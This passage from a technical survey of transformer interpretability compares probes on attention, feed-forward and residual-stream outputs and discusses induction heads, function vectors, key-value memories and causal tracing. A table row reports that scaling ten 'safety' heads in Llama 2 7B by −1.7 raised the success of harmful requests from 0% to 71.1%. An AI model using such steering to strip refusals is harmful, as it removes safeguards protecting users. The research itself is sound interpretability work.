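Diera and Scherp also decomposed the stream with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a vector from a few of many learned features. They trained probes on these features and set the most heavily weighted ones to zero. In Llama, this removed the probe's correct prediction in 62% of antonym examples but only 35% of hypernym examples. Adding the same kind of features to unrelated pairs moved about 70% of them towards hypernymy, so they concluded that the model represents hypernymy redundantly. They acknowledge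 that they measured the probe's predictions, not the model's output. Zeroing the features that a linear probe weights most heavily will almost inevitably change its predictions, whether or not the model uses those features.

### Other comparisons at the same layer

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. They compared the outputs of attention heads with the residual stream in BERT and several more recent models. For base forms, accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the stream. For inflection, accuracy was 0.7 to 1.0 on both, but consistently higher on the stream.

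The architecture would lead us to expect a large gap for base forms. The embedding has already put the word's identity into the stream at that position, so an attention head doesn't need to copy it there again. A low score for the attention output therefore doesn't mean that attention represents words poorly.

The result was different for harmfulness. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports linear probes for categories of harmful content in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Mean accuracy on held-out test data was 0.90 for attention outputs and 0.89 for the stream, a negligible difference. On data from a different distribution, it was 0.65 for attention outputs and 0.60 for the stream. This gap is more interesting because detectors have to work on unfamiliar text. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on several words together, so attention has more to contribute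 than it does for base forms. Researchers also probe single heads to decide where to steer a model, but a good probe score doesn't guarantee that steering a head will strongly affect behaviour.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, went further inside the layers. They used only the sign of each coordinate, positive or negative, to detect 175 concepts such as animals, emotions and code constructs. They represented each concept with up to 50 tokens, and ran every token in the vocabulary through the model alone, after a start-of-text marker. For a concept and a coordinate $d$, let $p_d^+$ be the fraction of the concept's tokens with a positive sign and $p_d^-$ the same fraction for all other tokens. The score is

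$$\text{Score}_d = \frac{1 + \left| p_d^+ - p_d^- \right|}{2}$$

A coordinate whose sign is unrelated to the concept scores 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1. The table gives the best coordinate's score, averaged over concepts, three quarters of the way through each model. The keys and values are from the attention heads, and the last column is for the feed-forward units' activations before the output matrix.

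| Model | Residual stream | Keys | Values | Feed-forward activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.924 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.871 | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.883 |

No column is highest in all three models. The feed-forward activations have an advantage because there are many more of them, four times as many as stream coordinates in Gemma. A larger set is more likely to contain one that truly tracks a concept, and also more likely to contain one that matches it by chance. Chance alone explains little of the gap. Random sets of 50 tokens reached about 0.63 on Gemma's stream, and by a rough calculation, four times as many coordinates would raise that by only about 0.01, while the actual gap is 0.047.

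When Nalagatla and colleagues combined many coordinates into one detector, the difference almost disappeared. In a separate test on four models, the AUROC of feed-forward activations was within 0.01 of the residual stream's. This suggests that much of the gap in the best-coordinate score reflects how well concepts align with single coordinates more than how much information each vector contains.

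The table covers keys, values and unit activations, so it can't be used to rank attention outputs against feed-forward outputs. Each input is also a single token after a fixed marker, which leaves very little context for attention to combine. Every vector in the model is a function of that token and can't contain anything beyond its identity. Differences between the columns can therefore only come from how easily a given method reads the information.

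### What a feed-forward output can contain

The same reasoning applies to feed-forward layers on any text, because each one reads only the stream at its own token. If its output reveals something about a concept, that stream must have contained it. With $C$ for the concept and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, this gives

$$I(C;\, m_i^{\ell}) \le I(C;\, \tilde{x}_i^{\ell})$$

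Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It applies to everything any method could extract, while a linear probe extracts only what a weighted sum can recover. A feed-forward layer can therefore make a linear probe more accurate without adding information.

Suppose that two stream coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each take the value +1 or −1, and that the concept is present when they are equal. A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ can get at most three of the four combinations right. A feed-forward layer with two units can compute $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, -a-b)$ and write their sum in a new direction. The sum is 2 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on the output is always right. The stream already contained the concept, so the rise in accuracy from 75% to 100% does not show that the feed-forward layer supplied it from its weights. But the layer has made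 the concept easier for later components to use, because they also read the stream through linear maps.

The inequality does not apply to averages over tokens. Suppose a stream coordinate is +1 and −1 at the two tokens of one text, and 0 at both tokens of another. Its average is 0 for both texts. If a feed-forward layer outputs the coordinate's absolute value, the average output is 1 for the first text and 0 for the second, so it separates texts that the averaged stream cannot. The averaged feed-forward output in Diera and Scherp's experiment could also have contained information missing from the averaged stream, so the inequality does not guarantee their finding that the stream scored higher.

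### What attention adds and what a sum can lose

An attention output can contain more information about a concept than the residual stream it is added to, because it draws on other positions. In "The word dog relates to animal", the embedding of "animal" contains nothing about dogs. After an attention head copies information from "dog", the stream at "animal" can carry information about the pair. The two tokens' streams together already contained this information, and attention only moved it to a new position.

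Pythia-70M runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, so a feed-forward block can't use what attention adds in the same layer. This doesn't explain why feed-forward outputs had no clear advantage in the smaller models, because GPT-2 runs the two blocks in sequence and showed the same pattern.

The stream leaving a layer can be harder to decode than the outputs added to it. If a layer writes exactly the negative of what was there, the sum is zero, even though the layer's output contains all the information. Partial interference seems more likely in practice. Suppose an attention output is +1 along some direction when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, while earlier layers have left unrelated values there with a standard deviation of 3. A probe on the attention output is always right, but a probe that reads only this direction of the stream is right about 63% of the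 time if the unrelated values follow a normal distribution. A probe that reads the whole stream can do better if other directions reveal those unrelated values, because it can subtract them.

This could explain why probes decode hyponyms in small models and harmfulness in Llama more accurately from attention outputs than from the stream. None of these studies tested that explanation. One could test it by removing the earlier writes from the stream step by step and checking whether the probe improves.

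Liang and colleagues express the general argument as an ordering. The complete set of separate writes, including the embedding, is at the top and determines the stream. The stream determines the token probabilities, and those determine the probabilities of different meanings. Each step can lose information but can't add any. A single attention or feed-forward output is only one member of the set of writes, so the ordering doesn't place it above or below the stream.

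They also distinguish the information a vector contains from the information a given kind of probe can use, and they tested how much the sum loses in practice. Their probes predicted whether a model's answer to a question was correct, for three models on three sets of questions. Adding features from the separate writes to features from the stream raised the AUROC in seven of the nine cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one, with changes ranging from −0.005 to +0.009. For this concept and these probes, summing the writes lost very little. The larger feature set included the smaller one, so the one decrease must have come from the extra features making the probe harder to train well, not from missing information.

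Giving a probe one vector and then adding a second is more informative than comparing their separate scores, because both vectors can score highly by containing the same information. Liang and colleagues split the final stream into the directions the unembedding matrix expresses strongly and those it expresses weakly. The weak part alone predicted correctness well, but adding it to the strong part hardly improved the prediction. A feed-forward output and the stream that contains it can just as easily overlap in this way.

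### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

A high score might also reflect what the probe learned during training. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Li and Subramani used one in which every distinct word form received a random label. "Walked" might belong to class 7 in every sentence, for no reason. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its class. They trained identical probes on the real and the random labels and took the difference in accuracy, called selectivity:

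$$\text{Sel}_{\ell} = \text{Acc}_{\ell}^{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\ell}^{\text{control}}$$

For inflection, selectivity was about 0.4 to 0.6, so the probes did much better than memorisation alone would allow. For base forms it was close to zero, even in early layers where accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0. Li and Subramani attribute this high accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But a word nearly always determines its base form, so memorising the base form of each word is a legitimate way to do the task. The control probe could succeed only if the vectors identified the word, so selectivity near zero doesn't show whether the model represents "walk" and "walked" as forms of one word.

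The control also changes the comparison between vectors. On inflection, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.5 for both attention outputs and the stream, and only slightly higher for the stream. Control tasks can also help in choosing a probe. A small neural network predicted base forms slightly more accurately than a linear probe, but its selectivity was lower, which suggests that it had memorised more.

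The choice of probe can affect accuracy far more than the choice of vector. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe on the residual stream was right 31.85% of the time. An "attention probe", which learns how to weight different token positions, reached 87.98% at the same layer. Despite its name, it also read the residual stream, not attention outputs. Using only the linear probe, one might have concluded that the stream at that layer contained almost no information about the answer.

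The researchers also trained the attention probe on random labels, and it predicted the model's answers no better than chance. *Reasoning Theater* presents this as evidence that the original probe was reading out information rather than working out answers by itself. That conclusion is too strong if every question received its own random label, because even a probe able to solve the questions would have no pattern to learn. In Hewitt and Liang's design, by contrast, each word keeps its label across sentences, so a probe can succeed by memorising the labels.

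A third control is to run the same analysis on a model with random weights. Nalagatla and colleagues did this for three models and got average scores of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. In two of the untrained models, none of the 175 concepts passed their detection threshold, and in the third, 11 did. Most of the structure they found therefore comes from training, not from the architecture or the scoring method.

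### A concept's direction changes with depth

Comparing layers is also difficult because the direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it changes from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 models. It estimated each direction as the difference between the two groups' average residual streams at the last token, using about 250 pairs of texts. It then divided the layers into regions, each around a peak in how well the two groups separate, and compared the directions at the start and end of each region.

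The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. To check how much of this was estimation error, Henry split the pairs in half and estimated the direction twice at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, or about 14 degrees. However, he measured this at the layers with the clearest separation, and estimates at the start of a region are probably noisier. The average also depends on how finely the method divides the layers, because directions have fewer layers over which to change in a short region. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

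The sum of writes explains how a direction can turn even though layers only add to the stream. Let $d^{\ell}$ be the difference between the average streams of the two groups after layer $\ell$, and let $\delta a^{\ell}$ and $\delta m^{\ell}$ be the same differences for the attention and feed-forward outputs. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so

$$d^{\ell} = d^{\ell-1} + \delta a^{\ell} + \delta m^{\ell}$$

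If later layers add a difference at right angles to the original one and about 3.4 times as long, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.285. The original difference is still fully present, so a probe that reads it could still work. But the cosine could be the same if later layers had cancelled part of the original difference. Testing the old probe on the later layer can distinguish the two cases. The same equation can also be used to trace a probe's score back to the layers that contributed to it.

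The equation also shows why each vector needs its own probe. The difference $\delta a^{\ell}$ can point in a different direction from $d^{\ell}$, so a probe trained on the stream may fail to distinguish the two groups from their attention outputs, even when those outputs separate the groups perfectly. Applying the stream's probe to the attention output measures how much attention contributes to that probe's score, not whether the attention output contains the concept.

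Differences in depth can also look like differences between methods. Henry removed a concept's direction either where separation peaked or just after the region around the peak, and measured how well the final layer still separated the two groups. Removal after the region worked better in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%), but most of the advantage came from acting later, when fewer layers remain to rebuild the concept. When he compared those layers with others at similar depth, removal after the region worked better in only 263 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The result therefore doesn't establish that a settled direction makes a better probe. The same confusion can arise if a study compares the best layer for attention outputs with the best layer for the stream, and the two layers are far apart.

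Changes in direction between layers also affect methods that decode a vector into words without training a probe on labels. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the stream at an earlier layer, which assumes that directions there already have their final meaning. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction for each layer. Liang and colleagues describe a newer method, the J-lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), which uses a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, for this correction. A related method, J-space, decomposes the stream into directions that correspond to tokens in the vocabulary, to look for content the model could put into words. All of these methods apply a fixed calculation to the stream, so a concept that becomes visible only with a better lens was already in the stream.

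## What kind of information do attention outputs carry?

A probe can show that an attention output contains a concept, but not how the concept got there, so researchers study what individual heads write to the residual stream. Some heads copy single tokens, while others carry the meaning of a whole word or the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

### How a head forms its write

A head's attention weights determine which positions it reads from, and the product of its output and value matrices, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from them. Unlike the attention weights, the product is the same for every text, so Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) use it in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* to work out what a head would extract from any given residual stream vector.

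In Llama 2 7B, each head's value matrix turns a stream vector of 4,096 numbers into 128, and its output matrix turns those 128 back into 4,096. The head can't pass on anything in the source vector that doesn't affect the 128 numbers. It can also write to different directions from those it reads. For example, it might read a word's identity from the directions where the embedding put it, and write to the directions that the unembedding matrix turns into a high score for that word.

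Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone can mislead because they don't reflect the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the start-of-text token, whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a name whose vector has length 5. The name then contributes a vector of length 0.5 to the head's output, and the start token only 0.09. Heads often attend heavily to the start token like this. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) therefore multiply each weight by the length of its value vector before comparing heads.

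### Continuing a repeated sequence

Induction heads are the best-known example of copying. Suppose a text begins with the tokens "w", "ax", "wing" and "flew", and then "w" appears again. The model can predict "ax" in four steps:

1. At "ax", a head in an early layer attends to the token before it and writes a direction that stands for "the previous token was w".
2. At the second "w", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token. This query matches the key at "ax", because the key matrix reads the direction from step 1.
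3. If the match gives "ax" a score of 5 and the other four positions score 0, softmax gives "ax" a weight of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 0.97.
4. The value and output matrices copy the identity of "ax" to the last position, and the readout turns it into a high logit for "ax".

By step 2, the stream at "ax" contains the token's own identity and that of the token before it. The key matrix extracts the preceding token's identity, while the value matrix extracts the token's own. Information can therefore determine where a head attends without appearing in the head's output. The example also needs two attention layers, because without the early head the key at "ax" would contain no information about "w".

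*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) looks for induction heads by giving models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. It scores each head by how strongly it attends from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, averaged over 1,000 sequences. The score measures only where a head attends, so a head with a high score could still write something other than a copy.

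Some attention heads transform what they attend to. The value and output matrices of a *successor head*, for example, turn an item into the next one in an order, such as "seventh" into "eighth". *Successor Heads* (2023) reports a test that changed the part of a token's representation that encodes its place in the order, then checked whether the head's top output changed to match. Raising the place worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Lowering it worked much less well because the heads favour later items.

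### Two heads that add and subtract

Some answers appear only when the outputs of several heads combine. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of this task, with six names and no feed-forward layers. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, while a model with two heads in the same layer was always right.

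One of the two heads wrote a vector that pointed roughly towards the sum of both names. The other wrote one that pointed roughly towards the correct name minus the incorrect one. With $c$ and $w$ for the directions of the correct and the wrong name, the attention output is approximately

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

A single head applies the same matrices to a name wherever it occurs, and its attention weights can't be negative, so it can't add a name at its first mention and subtract it at its second. Two heads can do this if one adds and the other subtracts. The heads in the trained model didn't split the work perfectly, since the subtracting head's output also pointed partly towards the sum. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the experiment shows what two heads can compute but doesn't test how well they would handle new names.

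### Tokens and word meanings

An induction head that copies one token at a time is of little use for translation, where the output shares no tokens with the input. In *The Dual-Route Model*, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words. Each prompt contained a sequence of random tokens and a word such as "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and the word's first token, "w". A corrupted version had different tokens in the first half. They patched one head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the final "w", and measured the probability of "ax". If the patch raises this probability, the head has passed on something about the word beyond its first token.

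They ranked the heads of four models in this way, and again by how much each head helped copy the next random token. The two rankings shared few top heads. As a control, they tested whether any head raised the probability of a random token two steps ahead. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so the heads were not just copying several tokens in a row.

The researchers distinguished the two kinds of head by ablating the top-ranked ones, replacing their outputs with their averages over ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the token-copying heads destroyed the model's ability to repeat nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating the word-copying heads, which they call concept induction heads, made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at verbatim copying. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, the model paraphrased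 sentences it was supposed to repeat. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of ablating token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

Concept induction heads seem to write information that is largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads from a prompt for translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

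### Function vectors

Heads can also carry information about what to do with a word. In-context learning is a model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked whether particular heads carry the task. They used over 40 tasks and proceeded as follows:

1. For each task, they averaged each head's write at the last token over many prompts with correct examples.
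2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short", and ran the model on these prompts.
3. During such a run, they replaced one head's write with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They averaged this effect over all tasks, picked the heads with the largest effects and added up those heads' average writes for one task. The sum is the function vector of that task.

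They then added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a new prompt. The table gives the accuracy over six tasks, first on prompts with shuffled answers and then on prompts with no examples.

| Model | Heads in the sum | Shuffled answers, without and with the vector | No examples, without and with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 of 448 | 39.1%, 90.8% | 5.5%, 57.5% |
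| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 of 2,816 | 32.5%, 90.7% | 6.7%, 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3%, 96.5% | 8.2%, 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word [word], it usually means" with the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

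The tokens that a function vector decodes to only partly explain its effect. The vector for capital cities, for instance, decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" through the model's readout, so it might work by raising the scores of likely answers. To test this, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decoded to the same 100 top tokens in the same proportions. On prompts without examples, the new vectors reached 58.1% for capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original vector, but only 4.8% for antonyms, compared with 48.2%. Most of what the antonym vector does therefore isn't visible in its top tokens. Function vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the vector only identifies the task and later components have to do it.

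Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead, from GPT-J runs with correct examples, gave 79.5% with shuffled answers but only 9.5% without examples. The average stream contains every head's output, but it also contains everything else the example prompts have in common, so adding it to another stream disturbs much more than the task. The low score without examples therefore doesn't show that the stream lacked the task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method, task vectors, which researchers take directly from the residual stream and also use to make a model do a task without examples.

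### What later work changed

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads.

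This correlation affects ablation results. Ablating induction heads without regard to overlap reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples more than ablating random heads did. But in models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The evaluation tasks were not used to find the heads.

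Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from different measures of in-context learning. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on that measure, though the difference shrank with scale. Induction heads also appeared earlier in training, at around step 1,000 of 143,000, compared with step 16,000 for function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads.

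In translation prompts, some attention heads carry the task and others carry the word to be translated. When Feucht and colleagues patched function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English rather than Russian. Patching concept induction heads instead changed the word. The two groups overlap, since in each of the two Llama models one head ranked highest both as a function-vector head and as a concept induction head.

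*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some heads in the middle layers, called symbolic induction heads, produce outputs that can also serve as function vectors. Its ablation experiments used low-scoring heads from the same layers as controls, which helps distinguish the effect of removing these particular heads from the effect of removing any heads in those layers.

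The method does not always work. In Yin and Steinhardt's tests, function vectors restored most of the lost accuracy in most models but not in Pythia 2.8B. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors were effective mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer. The study's researchers could not get them to work on Gemma 3 for prompts without examples.

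### Matching a concept with heads

Function-vector studies find heads by patching them one at a time. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, propose a cheaper method that compares each head's write with a vector for the concept. The concept vector $v_c$ can be a difference between average residual streams or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. For a set $D$ of texts with the concept, the score of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is

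$$\text{Score}_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \cos\!\left(a^{\ell,h}(p),\, v_c\right)$$

The researchers keep the highest-scoring heads and multiply their outputs by a number $s$ while the model runs. Of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B, they found five for each of "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French". They used five for reasoning, ten for safety, and three for each image category in a vision model. These numbers are partly a choice, because the researchers set the cut-off where they saw a gap in the sorted scores.

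| Concept and model | Heads | $s$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, Gemma 2 2B | 5 | −1 | French answers to French questions fell from 85.35% to 1.66% |
| Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 1.4 | Accuracy on maths problems rose from 84.61% to 85.44% |
| Reasoning, Gemma 7B | 5 | 1.2 | Accuracy on maths problems rose from 54.36% to 56.71% |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | 10 | −1.7 | Success rate of harmful requests rose from 0% to 71.1% |

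The French and safety effects are large, but the reasoning gains are small. Su and colleagues chose the scaling factors by search, and they built the reasoning vector from 100 questions in the same test set, though without using the answers.

As controls, Su and colleagues compared the French result with steering by the sparse-autoencoder feature itself, which at best left 3.98% of answers in French. For reasoning, they checked that common-sense and coding scores changed by less than two points. They did not compare their heads with randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear how much effect reversing any five heads in the same layers would have. Multiplying the heads' output by −1 also does more than ablate it, because it removes the output and then adds its negative. The result therefore shows that these heads can switch the language, but not that the model needs them to answer in French. Su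 and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causality and that a set of heads may be incomplete or too large.

The score has two weaknesses. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a write of length 0.1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores higher than a write of length 5 with a cosine of 0.2, although the longer write adds about eleven times as much along the concept vector. The method also compares heads in all layers with a single vector, while a concept's direction changes with depth, so it could miss a head that writes the concept in an earlier direction. All five French heads were in layer 16 or above. Su and colleagues take this as support for the view that models determine the output language in late layers, but the same pattern could arise if the French vector came from a late layer.

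### A head can only pass on what it reads

The data processing inequality also applies to heads, but a head reads the streams at all positions up to its own, so its output can carry information that no single position contains. For example, detecting a repeated word requires comparing two positions, and the attention weights can reflect that comparison. But the content that a head copies from a position was already in the stream there. Earlier feed-forward layers may have built it, as in the Colosseum example, where a feed-forward layer wrote "Rome" and a head only moved it.

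Concept induction heads fit this description. They attend mainly to the last token of a word, where earlier studies had found that models gather the meaning of the whole word. *Vector Arithmetic* tests the point more directly. Feucht and colleagues summed the products $W_O W_V$ of 80 concept induction heads in Llama 2 7B and applied the sum to the residual stream at a word. They checked whether, for example, Athens − Greece + China came closest to Beijing. This worked 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed stream. The heads' matrices are fixed linear maps, so they can't have supplied the facts about capitals and instead filtered out other information that interfered with the arithmetic.

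A similar argument applies to function vectors. Shuffling the answers in a prompt leaves the same words in it, so a head that copied only the identities of the answers would produce much the same output before and after shuffling. Replacing its output on the shuffled prompt with its average output on correct prompts would then have little effect. But replacing the outputs of the selected heads had large effects, and these heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples. The residual streams at those answers therefore probably contained information, computed by earlier layers, about how each answer related to its question.

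Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to separate what a head selects from what it finds. They compare a head's write with an average for the tokens involved. In simplified form, let $\alpha$ be the weight on a source token and $v$ the vector it supplies, with bars for their averages:

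$$\alpha v - \bar\alpha \bar v = (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\,\bar v + \alpha\,(v - \bar v)$$

The term with $\alpha - \bar\alpha$ reflects unusual attention to ordinary content, and the term with $v - \bar v$ reflects content that is unusual for that token, which earlier layers must have put there. Adler and colleagues found that the deviations from the average can serve as function vectors. Choosing heads by the size of their deviation worked about as well as choosing them by patching, and needed only one forward pass. Early in training, they could replace every head's attention with its average pattern without raising the loss on real text, but this stopped working around the time induction heads appeared.

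Even the term for unusual content doesn't show which earlier component produced that content, because both attention and feed-forward layers write to the source position. To find out, a researcher can ablate the earlier feed-forward writes at that position, hold the head's attention weights fixed and record the head's output again. If the concept disappears from the output, the head was passing on information that depended on those feed-forward layers.

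## What do feed-forward outputs carry, and are facts stored there?

A feed-forward layer responds to patterns in the residual stream at one token and adds vectors that training has linked to those patterns. When a model recalls a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, early and middle feed-forward layers seem to supply much of the information. The evidence is much weaker that each fact is stored in a single layer where a researcher can find and change it.

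### Units as keys and values

About two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading these layers as a kind of memory. In the formula $m = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, \tilde{x})$, let $k_u$ be row $u$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_u$ column $u$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Multiplying out gives

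$$m_i = \sum_{u} g(k_u \cdot \tilde{x}_i)\; v_u$$

The dot product measures how well the stream matches the "key" $k_u$, and the unit's activation multiplies the "value" $v_u$. If $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a dot product of 3 adds three times the value vector and a dot product of −2 adds nothing.

These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from the current text. Unlike attention weights, the coefficients don't have to sum to one, so hundreds of units can be strongly active at once. In gated layers like Llama's, a coefficient can be negative, so a unit can subtract its vector as well as add it, and some writes mainly cancel earlier ones.

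A feed-forward layer could store a fact this way, as in the Colosseum example, where one layer responded to the landmark's name and wrote a direction for "Rome".

### What activates the units and what they add

Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten units per layer, 160 in all, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated each unit most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one pattern for every unit, with an average of 3.6 per unit, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings.

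| Layer | Pattern the annotators found for one unit | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with the word "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | Military text ending with "base" or "bases" | Shallow and semantic |
| 10 | Something is part of something else | Semantic |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | Semantic |
| 16 | Television shows | Semantic |

Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common from layer 10. Deleting the last token of the input text also affected the units' activations less in upper layers, which fits this division. However, only one annotator labelled each unit, and the annotators saw only the texts that activated it most strongly. A unit may respond more weakly to many texts that don't fit its pattern, and those responses also enter the residual stream.

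Geva and colleagues examined what each unit adds by multiplying its value vector by the unembedding matrix and taking the highest-scoring token. They then took the sentence beginning that activated the unit most and checked whether its next token was the same. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random token. A random token is a weak baseline, because always guessing "the" would do far better. Some individual units are more convincing. For example, the value vector of one unit in layer 15 decodes to "part", which was the next word in 92% of the unit's top 50 examples.

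The low match in early layers may only mean that the unembedding matrix can't decode directions there. Even in upper layers, a single unit rarely determines the output. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 units were active on a typical text, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its units. A concept can therefore be visible in a feed-forward output without being visible in any single unit. This is one reason researchers train transcoders and other sparse dictionaries, although *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the units do almost as well.

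### Tracing one fact through a model

A unit that responds to time ranges contains knowledge about how phrases continue, which is different from a fact such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Dai and colleagues coined the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022 and claimed that the keys and values store facts as well as simple patterns.

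Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts by intervening on a running model. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters:

1. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every internal vector. The model predicts "Seattle".
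2. They ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of embeddings, so the model could no longer identify the subject well and "Seattle" became less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run but replaced one internal vector with the saved one, and let the rest of the model run on the result.
4. They measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose compared with step 2. This is the indirect effect of the restored vector.

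Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half, even though the stream at every other subject token was still noisy.

Meng and colleagues also restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers restore the outputs of several neighbouring layers at once because one layer's output has little effect by itself. The 6.6 points therefore reflect the combined effect of several layers, not a single layer.

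Meng and colleagues also tested whether the stream's effect depended on later feed-forward layers. They restored the stream at the subject but held the feed-forward outputs there at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then had hardly any effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. By the higher layers, the stream apparently already contained what the feed-forward layers would have added. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead caused no such loss of effect in the lowest layers.

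"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject at the subject's last token, that their outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Three stages of recall

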